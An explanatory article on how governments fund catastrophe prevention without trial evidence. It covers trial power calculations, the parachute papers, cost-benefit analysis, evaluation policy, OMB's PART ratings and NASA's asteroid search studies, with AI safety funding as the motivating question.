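# Government precedents for funding catastrophe prevention without trial evidence

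## Why can trials not show that a catastrophe was prevented?

Governments fund many programs to prevent disasters that have never happened or that happen too rarely to yield useful statistics. They search for asteroids, guard nuclear material, inspect reactors and store vaccines against diseases that may never spread. In the past few years, some governments and philanthropic donors have also begun funding AI safety, meaning research, testing and rules meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm on a very large scale.

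Donors disagree about how much evidence such a program should have before it gets money, including in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation does the most good. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a post on the movement's online forum, criticizes donors who back only large organizations with randomized trials behind them. Another post, *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, calls for evidence in the sense used in evidence-based policy making, finds none behind recent predictions that human-level AI is close, and argues against spending on AI risk.

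A common reply to this second position is that governments never ask for trials before spending money to prevent catastrophes, so AI safety should not have to produce them either. The strength of this reply depends on what governments did, whether they were right to do it, and why the trials are missing. A program that went without a feasible trial is much harder to defend than one that no trial could have tested.

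### What a trial needs

A randomized controlled trial assigns people or places by chance to receive a program or not, then compares their outcomes. People who choose a program usually differ from people who don't, and may be richer, healthier or more careful. With enough participants, random assignment evens out those differences, including the ones nobody thought to measure. The group without the program then stands in for the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the other group without it.

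Medicine has good reason to insist on this. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists 396 reversals, cases in which a trial contradicted an established practice. (Three prominent journals are not all of medicine, so the list gives no overall rate of error. It is still a long list.)

A trial needs many units to assign, a comparison group, and an outcome that occurs often enough to count. For a worldwide catastrophe, the only unit is the world itself, so there is no comparison group, and the outcome has not occurred so far.

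Suppose the risk of some worldwide catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a program halves it to 1 in 2,000. Researchers commonly plan a trial so that a real effect of the expected size has an 80% chance of showing up (the trial's "power"), while a program that does nothing has only a 5% chance of looking as if it made a difference (the "significance level"). For two risks $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard approximation for the number of observations needed in each arm is

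$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With $p_1=0.001$ and $p_2=0.0005$ the answer is about 47,000. The unit is the world-year: one entire world, watched for one year.

Over 47,000 world-years, the arm without the program would have about 47 catastrophes and the arm with it about 23 or 24. The gap between those counts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 8. The expected gap is 2.8 times that, which is just enough to distinguish the program's effect from chance. With fewer catastrophes, chance could too easily hide the difference.

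Even a program that removed the risk altogether would need about 8,000 world-years in each arm, because the comparison arm has to suffer several catastrophes before their absence in the other arm is evidence that the program worked. Using countries as the units would still take too long. If the catastrophe struck countries independently, at the same 1 in 1,000 a year, the original trial would take about 470 years with 200 countries divided into two groups. The disasters that worry people most, such as pandemics and nuclear war, also cross borders, so the countries would not count as 200 separate units.

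That leaves the historical record, which is short. For records with no events, statisticians use the "rule of three". If something has not happened in $n$ independent tries, the 95% upper limit on its chance per try is roughly $3/n$. This limit is the highest risk $p$ at which $n$ tries without the event would still have a 5% chance, so it solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$. The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear war, and counting each year as one try gives an upper limit of roughly 3.7% a year.

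This is a very weak bound. The quiet record cannot rule out a steady annual risk of 3.7%, which would mean about a 61% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 25 years, or a risk of one in a million. Lowering the bound below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 quiet years, and even then only if the risk had stayed constant, which seems unlikely for anything that depends on technology. The record also cannot show whether a program deserves credit for the lack of catastrophes. If the annual risk had been 1 in 1,000 without a program, there would still have been a 92% chance of 80 quiet years.

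### Hazard, component and outcome evidence

All of that concerns *outcome evidence*, which is evidence that a program changed how often the catastrophe happens or how many people it kills. Programs against catastrophe usually rest on two other kinds. *Hazard evidence* is evidence that the catastrophe can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *Component evidence* is evidence that a part of the defense works, for example that a telescope finds asteroids or a drug protects animals.

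A program can have strong evidence of one kind and weak evidence of another. For example, a government might store a vaccine against a virus that somebody could one day build in a laboratory. Researchers can give the vaccine to volunteers at random and measure their antibodies, so the component evidence might be excellent. The hazard evidence might be only a few experts' guesses about whether anyone would ever build the virus. There is no outcome evidence until someone releases it. The reverse is true of very large volcanic eruptions, where the geological record supplies decent hazard evidence but nobody has a tested way of stopping one.

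Trials of a program's components are often possible even when a trial of the whole program is not. An AI company could randomly send some requests through a safety filter and let others bypass it, then count the dangerous answers that reach users in each group. Such a trial might need a few thousand requests and an afternoon. It would show whether the filter blocks dangerous answers, but not whether blocking them makes a catastrophe less likely. "Trials are impossible" is therefore too broad a defense for a safety program, and a funder can reasonably ask why nobody has tested the parts that are easy to test.

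### The parachute argument

People who object to demands for trials often cite *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003), a spoof review in the *British Medical Journal*. Smith and Pell searched the medical databases for randomized trials of parachutes and found none. They noted that the evidence for parachutes is purely observational. Some people have survived long falls without one, and people who jump without one may have been in worse mental health to begin with. The paper concludes that we can either accept that common sense may apply "under exceptional circumstances" or forbid parachutes outside a proper trial.

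Smith and Pell's joke is fair, but their paper also contains the best counterexample. Observational studies had found less heart disease among women taking hormone replacement therapy, and doctors took this as a reason to prescribe it. Randomized trials then showed that the therapy increased the risk, and that the benefit that had seemed like common sense was a result of bias.

The two cases differ mostly in the size of the effect against a predictable background. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) tries to quantify this. One of its examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril, blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 intervals of ten seconds, and came out within ten seconds of treatment, the rate of removal rose by a factor of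 about 1,440 (counting half a spontaneous removal in the two hours, to avoid dividing by zero). An effect that large is convincing without random allocation. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests that a ratio above 10 very likely reflects a real effect, provided the result also has less than a 1% probability of being chance. For hormone therapy the ratio was around 2.

A program that halves the risk of a catastrophe also has a ratio of 2, which puts it with hormone therapy in the range where bias has misled people before. Its effect is also harder to judge because catastrophes are hard to predict. Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions by how well doctors can predict their course without treatment, from stable ones such as a birthmark to "probabilistic" future events such as a stroke. A catastrophe belongs to this last, least predictable class. Stroke researchers can at least compensate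 by enrolling thousands of patients.

In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues randomized 23 people, most of them investigators on the study, to jump from parked aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The average drop was 0.6 meters. No one in either group died or suffered a major injury, so the trial showed no benefit from parachutes. The team had approached 92 people, including some on aircraft at cruising altitude, but those at cruising altitude declined or did not qualify.

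For their satirical parachute trial, Yeh and colleagues calculated that 7 people per arm would give 99% power, because they expected 99% of the people without parachutes to die or suffer major injuries, and parachutes to prevent 95% of that harm. Seven is enough when nearly every control has the outcome, but if a catastrophe strikes one world in a thousand each year, a trial of preventing it would need 47,000 world-years.

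Yeh and colleagues' serious point was that a trial can miss a real benefit if the people who stand to benefit most refuse to take part. A trial could also miss the benefit of a defense against catastrophe if researchers test it only where there is no danger. Yeh and colleagues also remark that they could have gained statistical power by measuring softer outcomes, such as fear or loss of bladder control. Component evidence involves a similar tradeoff, because it measures outcomes that are common enough to count but further removed from the one people care about.

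In 2018, Hayes and colleagues examined whether medical practices that had been likened to parachutes really worked as well as parachutes. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* reports that most of these practices had already been through randomized trials, and that none of the successful ones came near a parachute's effect. This later paper also examines articles from 2016 to 2020, 21 of which compared a specific practice to a parachute. Trials had been completed for 14 of these practices. The results went against the practice in 7 cases, supported it in 5 and were mixed in 2. The largest benefit was 44 percentage points, compared with more than 99.999 for a parachute.

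*The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* matches some claims only loosely to the trials used to test them. One claim was that scanning critically ill patients is common sense, but the matched trial compared an immediate whole-body scan with conventional imaging plus selective scans. Patients in both arms got imaging, so the trial hardly refutes the claim. A few bad matches don't overturn the general finding that people who compare a practice to a parachute are poor judges of whether the comparison fits.

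Treatments that may have very large effects occasionally appear. One example is the cancer drug dostarlimab, discussed in *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes*. In a non-randomized study, all of the first 12 patients with a particular kind of rectal cancer had a complete clinical response.

The parachute argument therefore supports catastrophe prevention less strongly than its users tend to assume. Parachutes need no trial because there is already overwhelming evidence of what happens to people who jump with and without them. A program to prevent nuclear war or an AI disaster has no such record. A trial of the program is impossible, but that is not evidence that it works. Hayes and colleagues' finding does not transfer neatly either, because it concerns practices that researchers could test on patients. A funder who accepts both points still has to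 base the decision on something other than trials.

### Weighing costs and benefits without outcome evidence

The usual government tool for this is *cost-benefit analysis*, which compares a measure's costs with its expected benefits in money, including the value of lowering the risk of death. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million lives counts as losing 1,000 lives.

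To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*, the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 million. It is not a price at which a particular person may be allowed to die.

*Discounting* reduces the value of future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Avoiding $1 million of harm 50 years from now counts as about $228,000 today at a 3% annual rate, but about $34,000 at 7%. When a program's benefits may be decades away, the choice of rate can determine whether they outweigh its costs.

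Suppose the earlier program, which halves a 1 in 1,000 annual risk, guards against a catastrophe that would kill a million people. Expected deaths fall by 500 a year, which at $10 million each is worth $5 billion. If the program costs $1 billion a year, it easily passes a cost-benefit test. If it cuts the risk by only 5%, the benefit is $500 million and it fails. Break-even analysis would put the threshold at a 10% cut, but no feasible trial could show whether the program's effect is above or below that.

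*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes such as nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. The argument does not rely on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, but it does require estimates of how likely the disasters are and how far spending would reduce the risk. Those estimates have to come from hazard evidence, component evidence and judgment.

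## How much ordinary government spending rests on trials?

Governments seldom have trial evidence even for programs that researchers could easily test, such as job training or tutoring. A critic who wants trials before anyone funds AI safety is therefore setting a standard that most government spending doesn't meet. But much of that spending lacks trial evidence because nobody bothered to run the trials, which is a poor reason to skip them elsewhere.

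### From welfare experiments to the Evidence Act

Large social trials in the United States began in the late 1960s, when researchers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania randomly chose poor families to receive a guaranteed minimum income. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, federal officials usually required states to run a randomized trial in return for exemptions from federal welfare rules. Welfare, unlike catastrophe prevention, suits trials because one county can supply thousands of applicants to assign, and payroll records show within a year or two whether people in the new program earn more.

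The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a nonprofit founded in 2001, pressed Congress and federal agencies to do the same across social policy. In 2002 Congress created the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education, which began funding trials of teaching methods and school programs.

The evidence-based policy movement's broadest law is the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act. Large agencies must appoint an evaluation officer, list the questions they most need to answer over the next few years, and publish a yearly evaluation plan. The Act does not require trials, and an agency can keep funding a program whatever the evaluations show.

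### How a tiered grant works

Tiered evidence grants do tie money to results. Agencies award small sums to test promising ideas and larger ones to replicate practices with strong evidence, as GAO's *Tiered Evidence Grants* (2016) explains. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.)

One of the first was Investing in Innovation, an education program that began in 2009 and had three tiers. Suppose a nonprofit has a new way of teaching fractions:

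1. It has a plausible theory and perhaps a small study, so it applies for a development grant, worth up to $5 million in the first competition.
2. Part of the money pays an independent evaluator, who compares pupils taking the new lessons with pupils who don't, ideally in a randomized trial.
3. If the pupils learn more, the nonprofit can cite that study in an application for a validation grant of up to $30 million. It then tries the lessons in more schools, with another evaluation.
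4. Strong results at that stage can support a scale-up grant of up to $50 million.

Applicants can start at a higher level if they already have good studies, but they stay at the lowest level if their lessons fail, because they have no good results to cite. This gives them a reason to choose methods that have already worked and to measure the results properly.

The federal home visiting program, which sends nurses and other trained visitors to pregnant women and new parents, works differently. States must spend at least three quarters of their grants on models that meet a federal evidence standard, and can use the rest for promising but less proven ones. The Social Innovation Fund, which Congress stopped funding after 2016, gave money to grantmaking organizations that then picked and evaluated local nonprofits. America Forward's *Unlocking Innovation in Evidence Funds* (2023) counts nine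 federal evidence funds, including these two and the successor to Investing in Innovation. (America Forward campaigns for such funds.)

Tiered-evidence grants made up about 0.13% of federal grant money in 2016. Six programs had almost $800 million in total, according to Giving Compass' *What you need to know about tiered-evidence grantmaking*, and GAO put all federal grants that year at more than $600 billion.

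### How much spending anyone evaluates

The best-known estimate for the whole US budget comes from Orszag and Bridgeland (2013), who served in the White House under Obama and George W. Bush respectively. In *Can Government Play Moneyball?*, they wrote that less than $1 of every $100 of government spending is backed by even the most basic evidence.

People often repeat this figure, but its stated basis is only "our rough calculations". It also covers all spending, and a large part of the federal budget goes on pensions and interest on the national debt. No trial is needed to show that pensions give retirees income. The share of testable spending with evidence behind it must be higher, though probably still low. In a survey of federal managers that Results for America (2019) cites, 39% did not know whether their program had been evaluated in the past five years, and another 18% said it had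 not.

The British figures are firmer because officials went through a list of projects. The National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021) reports that in 2019 only 8% of spending on the government's major projects, £35 billion out of £432 billion, had robust evaluation plans. Global Government Forum's *What you find when you evaluate the effectiveness of government spending* notes that this covered nine of 108 projects. These evaluations were only planned, and a robust plan need not include a trial, so the share with trial evidence must have been smaller.

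Evaluation planning has since improved. The Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) found that 34% of 227 projects, accounting for 45% of the cost, had robust evaluation plans. The 2019 review looked only at plans to measure a project's impact, and the closest comparable figure in the 2025 review is 31% of projects. Robust plans were in place for 68% of infrastructure and construction projects but only one of the 44 military projects (2%).

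Feasibility doesn't explain all of the gap. Project teams told the reviewers that senior staff saw evaluation as a "luxury", and some teams had started planning it too late to collect the data. The Evaluation Task Force now wants the Treasury to require an evaluation plan before it approves a major project's spending. The Task Force has also published model plans for four projects and trained more than 375 project reviewers, according to its *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan*.

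Britain also has the What Works centres, a network the government launched in 2013 to collect and commission evidence on subjects such as schools, policing and local growth. The Education Endowment Foundation, which covers schools, has funded many randomized trials. Most centres can only advise. The main exception is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, whose approval of a drug generally obliges the health service in England to pay for it.

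What Works Growth says in *Evaluation and the Green Book Review* that evaluation still "lags behind appraisal". Appraisal means forecasting costs and benefits before the government spends the money, and evaluation means checking them afterwards. British officials appraise projects more consistently than they evaluate them, even with roads and railways, where evaluation is possible.

The Institute of Education Sciences, the main federal buyer of education trials in the United States, has shrunk drastically. In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, canceled 89 of the institute's contracts, with a face value of about $900 million. Layoffs the next month removed about 90% of the institute's staff. The Evidence Act requires agencies to plan evaluations but doesn't guarantee the money or staff to carry them out, so it could not prevent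 these cuts.

### The Program Assessment Rating Tool

From 2002 to 2008 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, tried to grade nearly every federal program on one scale. Those grades are the closest thing to a direct comparison between disaster-prevention programs and ordinary ones.

OMB and agency staff answered about 25 questions on each program, in four sections: purpose and design, strategic planning, management, and results. The questions covered, for example, whether the program's purpose was clear, whether it had met its long-term goals, and whether independent evaluations showed that it was effective. Answers in the first three sections were yes or no, while answers on results could also be "large extent" or "small extent" (OMB 2006).

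Each section produced a percentage score, and OMB's *Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) 2008 Annual Update* (2009) gives the weights:

$$\text{total}=0.2\times\text{purpose}+0.1\times\text{planning}+0.2\times\text{management}+0.5\times\text{results}$$

OMB rated programs Effective if they scored 85 or more, Moderately Effective at 70 to 84, Adequate at 50 to 69, and Ineffective below 50. It gave a separate rating, Results Not Demonstrated, to programs without acceptable goals or the data to track them. A program with perfect marks for purpose, planning and management had 50 points, so it needed only 70% on results to be rated Effective.

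Here are six programs meant to prevent disasters or limit the damage. The section scores and ratings come from OMB, and the totals are calculated with the formula above.

| Program | Year assessed | Purpose | Planning | Management | Results | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami warning | 2008 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 93.5 | Effective |
| Nonproliferation and International Security | 2008 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 93.5 | Effective |
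| Cooperative Threat Reduction | 2006 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 92 | Effective |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 2005 | 100 | 78 | 88 | 53 | 72 | Moderately Effective |
| Missile Defense | 2005 | 80 | 78 | 86 | 56 | 69 | Adequate |
| State and local preparedness grants | 2003 | 80 | 62 | 56 | 26 | 46 | Results Not Demonstrated |

OMB gave its top rating to both the National Nuclear Security Administration's nonproliferation work, in the second row, and *Strategic Offensive Capabilities*, the missiles, submarines and bombers of the US nuclear deterrent. No trial could show that either program had prevented a nuclear attack.

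OMB's evidence for these ratings was often a count of work done. One example is Cooperative Threat Reduction, which helped former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. Under "long-term outcome", *Detailed Information on the Cooperative Threat Reduction Assessment* includes 3,534 missiles and launchers eliminated by 2007, against a target of 3,524, and 15 Russian warhead storage sites with better security. These are output metrics, which count what a program did rather than the harm it averted. OMB also gave the program full marks for independent evidence of effectiveness, citing GAO reviews. In one of them, GAO had checked the program's annual report to Congress and found the data "generally well supported". That is good evidence that the missiles were gone, but it doesn't show whether anyone would otherwise have stolen or fired one.

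OMB was much more critical of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) grants to state and local health departments after the 2001 anthrax letters. *Detailed Information on the CDC: State and Local Preparedness Grants Assessment* calls each of the program's main goals, such as detecting a biological attack quickly, "essentially untestable" without an attack or other major emergency. The same is true of stopping nuclear theft. The difference was that Cooperative Threat Reduction had missiles to count, while the CDC was still working out what to measure.

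The grants also had more ordinary faults. They had no independent evaluation or efficiency targets, and Congress's formula distributed the money largely by population, which is a rough guide to need. Claims Journal's *D.C. Struggles to Ensure Public Spending is Helping U.S. Prepare for Bioterrorism* (2007) reported that the head of the CDC office that monitored health departments was still saying "We're not able to demonstrate accountability". The program nevertheless received $767 million that year.

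A program could survive without outcome evidence. The Strategic National Stockpile holds medicines and vaccines for emergencies, and *Detailed Information on the Strategic National Stockpile Assessment* reports that there were no data on lives saved. OMB accepted measures of readiness instead, including the number of treatments in storage and one successful delivery exercise a year.

Missile defense is a more troubling precedent, because much of the missing evidence was obtainable. Engineers can fire an interceptor at a dummy warhead and see whether it hits. Yet after the Pentagon had put its first interceptors in place, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reported in March 2005 that the system's performance "remains uncertain and unverified". OMB rated the program Adequate that year, and it went on to receive $9.4 billion in 2007, about 12 times as much as the preparedness grants. (In 2006 OMB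 gave the Pentagon's own *Test & Evaluation Programs* a rating of Results Not Demonstrated.)

OMB had graded 1,017 programs across the government and rated 817 of them "performing", meaning Adequate or better, according to the *About Us* page of its ratings website. It rated 27 Ineffective, and the other 173 had not demonstrated results. The Congressional Research Service's *The Bush Administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART)* records that observers disagreed about whether the tool validly measured effectiveness. The ratings show that the US government was willing to call a prevention program effective without outcome evidence, but they are much weaker evidence that it was right to do so.

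### Most programs disappoint in trials

The best reason to distrust ratings like these is that most large federal social programs tested in randomized trials have done poorly. Orszag and Bridgeland, quoted in HuffPost, wrote that the federal government had put 11 such programs, together costing more than $10 billion a year, through randomized trials since 1990. Ten of them showed "weak or no positive effects".

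Education has a longer record of trials. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy counted 90 programs and teaching methods that the Institute of Education Sciences had tested in randomized trials. Eleven had positive effects, and the other 79 had weak effects or none. Experienced people had thought most of these ideas were good enough to fund and test.

Programs with earlier evidence behind them do seem more likely to succeed. *Tiered Evidence Grants* (Lester, 2017) examined the education grants described above. Half of the validation and scale-up grants, which required more evidence at the start, produced positive impacts, compared with 20% of the development grants, according to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2017). The paper also found that some of the poor results came from badly designed or run evaluations. A program may work despite a disappointing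 trial, since a trial with too few participants can miss a modest benefit.

Even so, these failure rates are a problem for anyone who defends a prevention program on the grounds that it makes sense. The imaginary program discussed earlier costs $1 billion a year and, by halving the risk of a catastrophe, would bring benefits worth $5 billion a year. Suppose it either works as designed or does nothing. With a 50% chance of working, like the better-supported education grants, its expected benefit is $2.5 billion a year, well above its cost. At 20%, it breaks even. At one in 11, the rate for the large social programs, the expected benefit is about $455 million, less than half the cost.

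Nobody knows which of these rates, if any, is right for catastrophe prevention. A fence around a warhead store has a more direct job than a course for unemployed adults, so it may fail less often. But a useless defense against a rare catastrophe could keep receiving money for decades, whereas a school district finds out within a few years that its new reading program didn't work. A funder who can't run the trial should at least discount the designers' estimate of the benefit, and ask for component tests that would justify a smaller discount.

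## What evidence justified the search for dangerous asteroids?

Governments have perhaps better evidence about the risk of asteroid impacts than about any other catastrophe they pay to prevent. Astronomers can count the asteroids that pass near Earth and calculate how often one should hit. The rate doesn't depend on politics or technology and changes only over very long periods, so ancient craters are still evidence about the risk today. There is no similar evidence for nuclear war, because the past 80 years without one are a poor guide to the next 80.

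### From craters to impact rates

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) presents the US government's fullest case for the search. NASA had asked a team of astronomers and engineers whether it should start looking for smaller asteroids than those it was already tracking.

The team first needed to know how many dangerous asteroids there are. One method starts from craters on the Moon, because erosion has erased most of Earth's. Another starts from the asteroids a telescope has found and corrects for those it would have missed. Astronomers can also compare new discoveries with repeat sightings. If a telescope spots 100 more asteroids of a certain size and 60 are already in the catalog, the catalog holds about 60% of all asteroids that size.

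These methods don't agree perfectly. The crater counts implied far fewer small asteroids than the telescopes did, and the team went with the telescopes. It settled on

$$N(>D)=198\,D^{-2.354}$$

for the number of potentially hazardous asteroids wider than $D$ kilometers, meaning those whose orbits come within 7.5 million kilometers of Earth's. That gives about 20,000 wider than 140 meters. Each has roughly an 8.4 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, so one of them should hit about every 6,000 years. For asteroids wider than 1 kilometer, the interval is about 600,000 years.

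The team's estimate can be roughly checked against the 1908 Tunguska explosion, when an asteroid blew up over Siberia and flattened more than 2,000 square kilometers of forest. The team estimated that such explosions happen once every 600 to 1,000 years, which would give a 10 to 15% chance of one in the past century. Tunguska may have been a coincidence, but the team also noted that a smaller, more common kind of asteroid might have caused the damage, in which case the study's estimate of the danger is too low.

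Estimating deaths takes more guesswork. For impacts on land, the team could use research on nuclear explosions. An asteroid 100 meters wide would destroy everything within about 30 kilometers and, at an average spot on the globe, kill about 34,000 people. Asteroids of about that size hit Earth 2.1 times every 10,000 years, which works out to about 7 deaths a year on average.

Nobody has observed an impact big enough to disrupt the world's climate. The team assumed that an asteroid 1.6 kilometers wide would kill 10% of humanity, and added ten percentage points for each larger size class, up to 90% at 10 kilometers. It based these percentages on published models of the environmental effects, but they are a judgment.

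### The two search targets

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometer wide by the end of 2008. (These objects include some comets, which account for only about 1% of the risk.) Smaller asteroids could wreck a region but probably not the whole world. Earlier work had suggested that an impact might cause a worldwide disaster once in a million years and kill a billion people or more, an average of at least 1,000 deaths a year.

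By 2003 the search had found more than half of these large objects. The 2003 team recommended extending it to objects as small as 140 meters, because a catalog of 90% of the hazardous objects above that size would remove 90% of the risk from asteroids less than a kilometer wide. Two years later, Congress adopted that threshold in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects 140 meters or wider by 2020.

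### How the 2003 study added up the benefits

The team expected the asteroids still undiscovered after 2008 to cause 293 casualties a year. This is a long-run average, and in almost every year the real number would be zero. An impact whose blast kills anyone happens about once every 1,500 years. The team attributed 17% of the expected casualties to impacts on land, 53% to tsunamis and 30% to worldwide effects.

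The team priced this by scaling an American value of a statistical life, $6.96 million, down to average world income, which gave $1.6 million. It added $98,000 per person for property, equal to 20 years of world output per head.

It then simulated 28 possible search systems, allowing for clouds, moonlight and other observing problems, and compared the simulator's results with data from LINEAR, the telescope survey that had found more than half of the hazardous asteroids then known. This is good component evidence because the designs, though new, were for a task that existing surveys already performed.

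A search can help in two ways. *Cataloging* means finding an asteroid and working out its orbit, ideally decades before any collision, so that there is time to push it off course. *Warning* means spotting an uncataloged asteroid days to months before it hits, when people can still leave but the buildings have to stay. For each size of asteroid, the yearly benefits are

$$B_{\text{catalog}}=C\,(h_P+h_I)\qquad\qquad B_{\text{warning}}=W\,(1-C)\,h_P$$

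where $C$ is the share of asteroids already in the catalog, $W$ is the chance of spotting an uncataloged one on its final approach, and $h_P$ and $h_I$ are the expected yearly losses of life and property in dollars.

Suppose asteroids of one size cause expected losses of $100 million a year in lives and $6 million in property, and that $W$ is 80%. When 40% of these asteroids are in the catalog, cataloging is worth $42.4 million a year and warning is worth $48 million. When 90% are in the catalog, cataloging is worth $95.4 million a year and warning is worth $8 million. The catalog remains useful after the telescope shuts down, when warning is no longer possible.

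One of the systems was a 1-meter telescope in low Earth orbit, which would cost $222.8 million to build, launch and run for ten years. The study estimates a return of 20.7 times the cost over ten years, or about $4.6 billion, and 40.3 times over 20 years. The telescope would remove about 85% of the sub-kilometer risk in its first decade. Systems that could reach 90% within 20 years would cost between $236 million and $397 million.

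The team also ran the numbers with lower and higher estimates of the hazard:

| Hazard estimate | Casualties per year | Share from tsunamis | Ten-year return on the orbiting telescope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 81 | 62% | 4.9 times cost |
| Nominal | 293 | 53% | 20.7 times cost |
| Maximum | 1,105 | 29% | 81.8 times cost |

### Weak points in the study

The catalog formula counts every discovered asteroid as harmless. That is correct for most asteroids, because their orbits will miss Earth, but one on a collision course is harmless only if it is successfully deflected. In 2003 nobody had tried to deflect an asteroid. NASA's team wrote only that a mission "could presumably prevent the impact", and left the price of the mission out of the costs.

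Even if the telescope's whole benefit depended on deflection, about a 5% chance of deflection working would be enough for the telescope to pay for itself in ten years. A deflection mission would be necessary only if an asteroid were on its way, and the chance that one wider than 140 meters will hit in the next century is about 1.7%.

The tsunami estimate was a bigger problem. One critic had argued that waves from smaller impacts would break on the continental shelf and lose much of their force before reaching the coast. The team itself expected perhaps 10% of the people in the flooded areas to die, and described its tsunami "casualties" as a stand-in for property damage. Yet the benefits are so large that it must have valued every person in those areas at the full $1.6 million. If it had counted only the expected deaths, the largest ten-year benefit from any telescope would have been about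 $2.8 billion, not $4.6 billion.

Another problem is that the study's sample spreadsheet corrects for inflation of 2.9% a year but applies no further discount, so a life saved in 2100 counts as much as one saved in 2010. If the orbiting telescope's ten-year benefit arrives evenly from 2008 to 2017, discounting it at 7% a year cuts the return from 20.7 to about 11.

If all the doubtful assumptions were wrong at once, with the minimum hazard, no tsunamis and a 7% discount rate, the telescope would still return almost exactly its cost in ten years. (This calculation is rough, since it assumes that the telescope is equally good at dealing with every kind of impact.) So the case for searching is quite robust, but the advertised return of 20 to 1 depends on those assumptions.

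The case for the orbiting telescope is weaker than the case for searching. A 1-meter telescope on Mauna Kea in Hawaii would cost $34.7 million and return about $4.1 billion in the same ten years. The orbiting telescope would cost $188 million more and return about $480 million more, which is less than $3 for each extra dollar spent. Its advantage would grow after the ten years because its catalog would be more complete.

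The team was not neutral, either. Its chair ran the asteroid survey LINEAR, and its members included the head of another survey and the manager of NASA's near-Earth object office.

### What changed in 2017

NASA commissioned an update from a team that included several members of the first. With better damage models and a fuller count of asteroids, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, estimated the risk remaining in 2023 at about 180 casualties a year, worth $757 million. They attributed 95% of this risk to worldwide effects, about 5% to impacts on land and almost none to tsunamis.

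Congress wrote the 140-meter target into law based on a hazard that turned out to be much smaller. In 2003, land impacts and tsunamis together were estimated to cause about 205 casualties a year, and the target existed mainly to remove that risk. By 2017 the estimate was about 10. Further discoveries explain part of the drop, but the largest source of casualties in the 2003 estimate had also nearly disappeared from the later one.

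The search still passed the test, for a somewhat different reason. A survey able to find 140-meter asteroids would also find most of the larger undiscovered ones, and Stokes and colleagues expected it to bring the total below 80 casualties a year. At their average value per casualty, that reduction is worth at least $420 million a year. They priced suitable systems at $750 million to $2 billion, so a finished catalog would repay its cost in two to five years. That is a good return, but much smaller than the one projected in the 2003 study.

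### Testing the parts

NASA did not test deflection until September 2022. In the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters wide that circles a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid was a danger to Earth. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit, previously just under 12 hours, by about 33 minutes.

DART had no control group, but it didn't need one because Dimorphos would have stayed on its course without the impact, and the change in that course was far too large to be a measurement error. One well-chosen test was enough to show that a spacecraft can hit a small asteroid and move it.

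The deflection test involved only one asteroid, which astronomers had known about for years. Another might be heavier or more loosely held together, or might be found too late to deflect. Other proposed methods, such as towing an asteroid with a spacecraft's gravity or setting off a nuclear explosion nearby, remain untried. The test also came 19 years after NASA's team had assumed that deflection would work. Given how low the break-even chance was, a funder in 2003 would have been right to start the search without the test, but could fairly have asked for an earlier one.

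Cataloging usually removes risk by showing that an asteroid was never going to hit. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), the estimated chance that a newly discovered asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1% in January 2025, and NASA alerted other agencies and the United Nations. More observations in February reduced the chance to almost nothing.

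Astronomers have been less reliable at warning of approaching asteroids. In July 2019 they discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 meters wide on the day it flew past, well inside the Moon's orbit. The next year they found another, possibly as wide as 200 meters, only after it had passed.

### Slow funding

NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. As of April 2025, it had found about 45% of the near-Earth objects 140 meters or wider, up from 24% in September 2014. The NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that the search never had enough money to meet the deadline.

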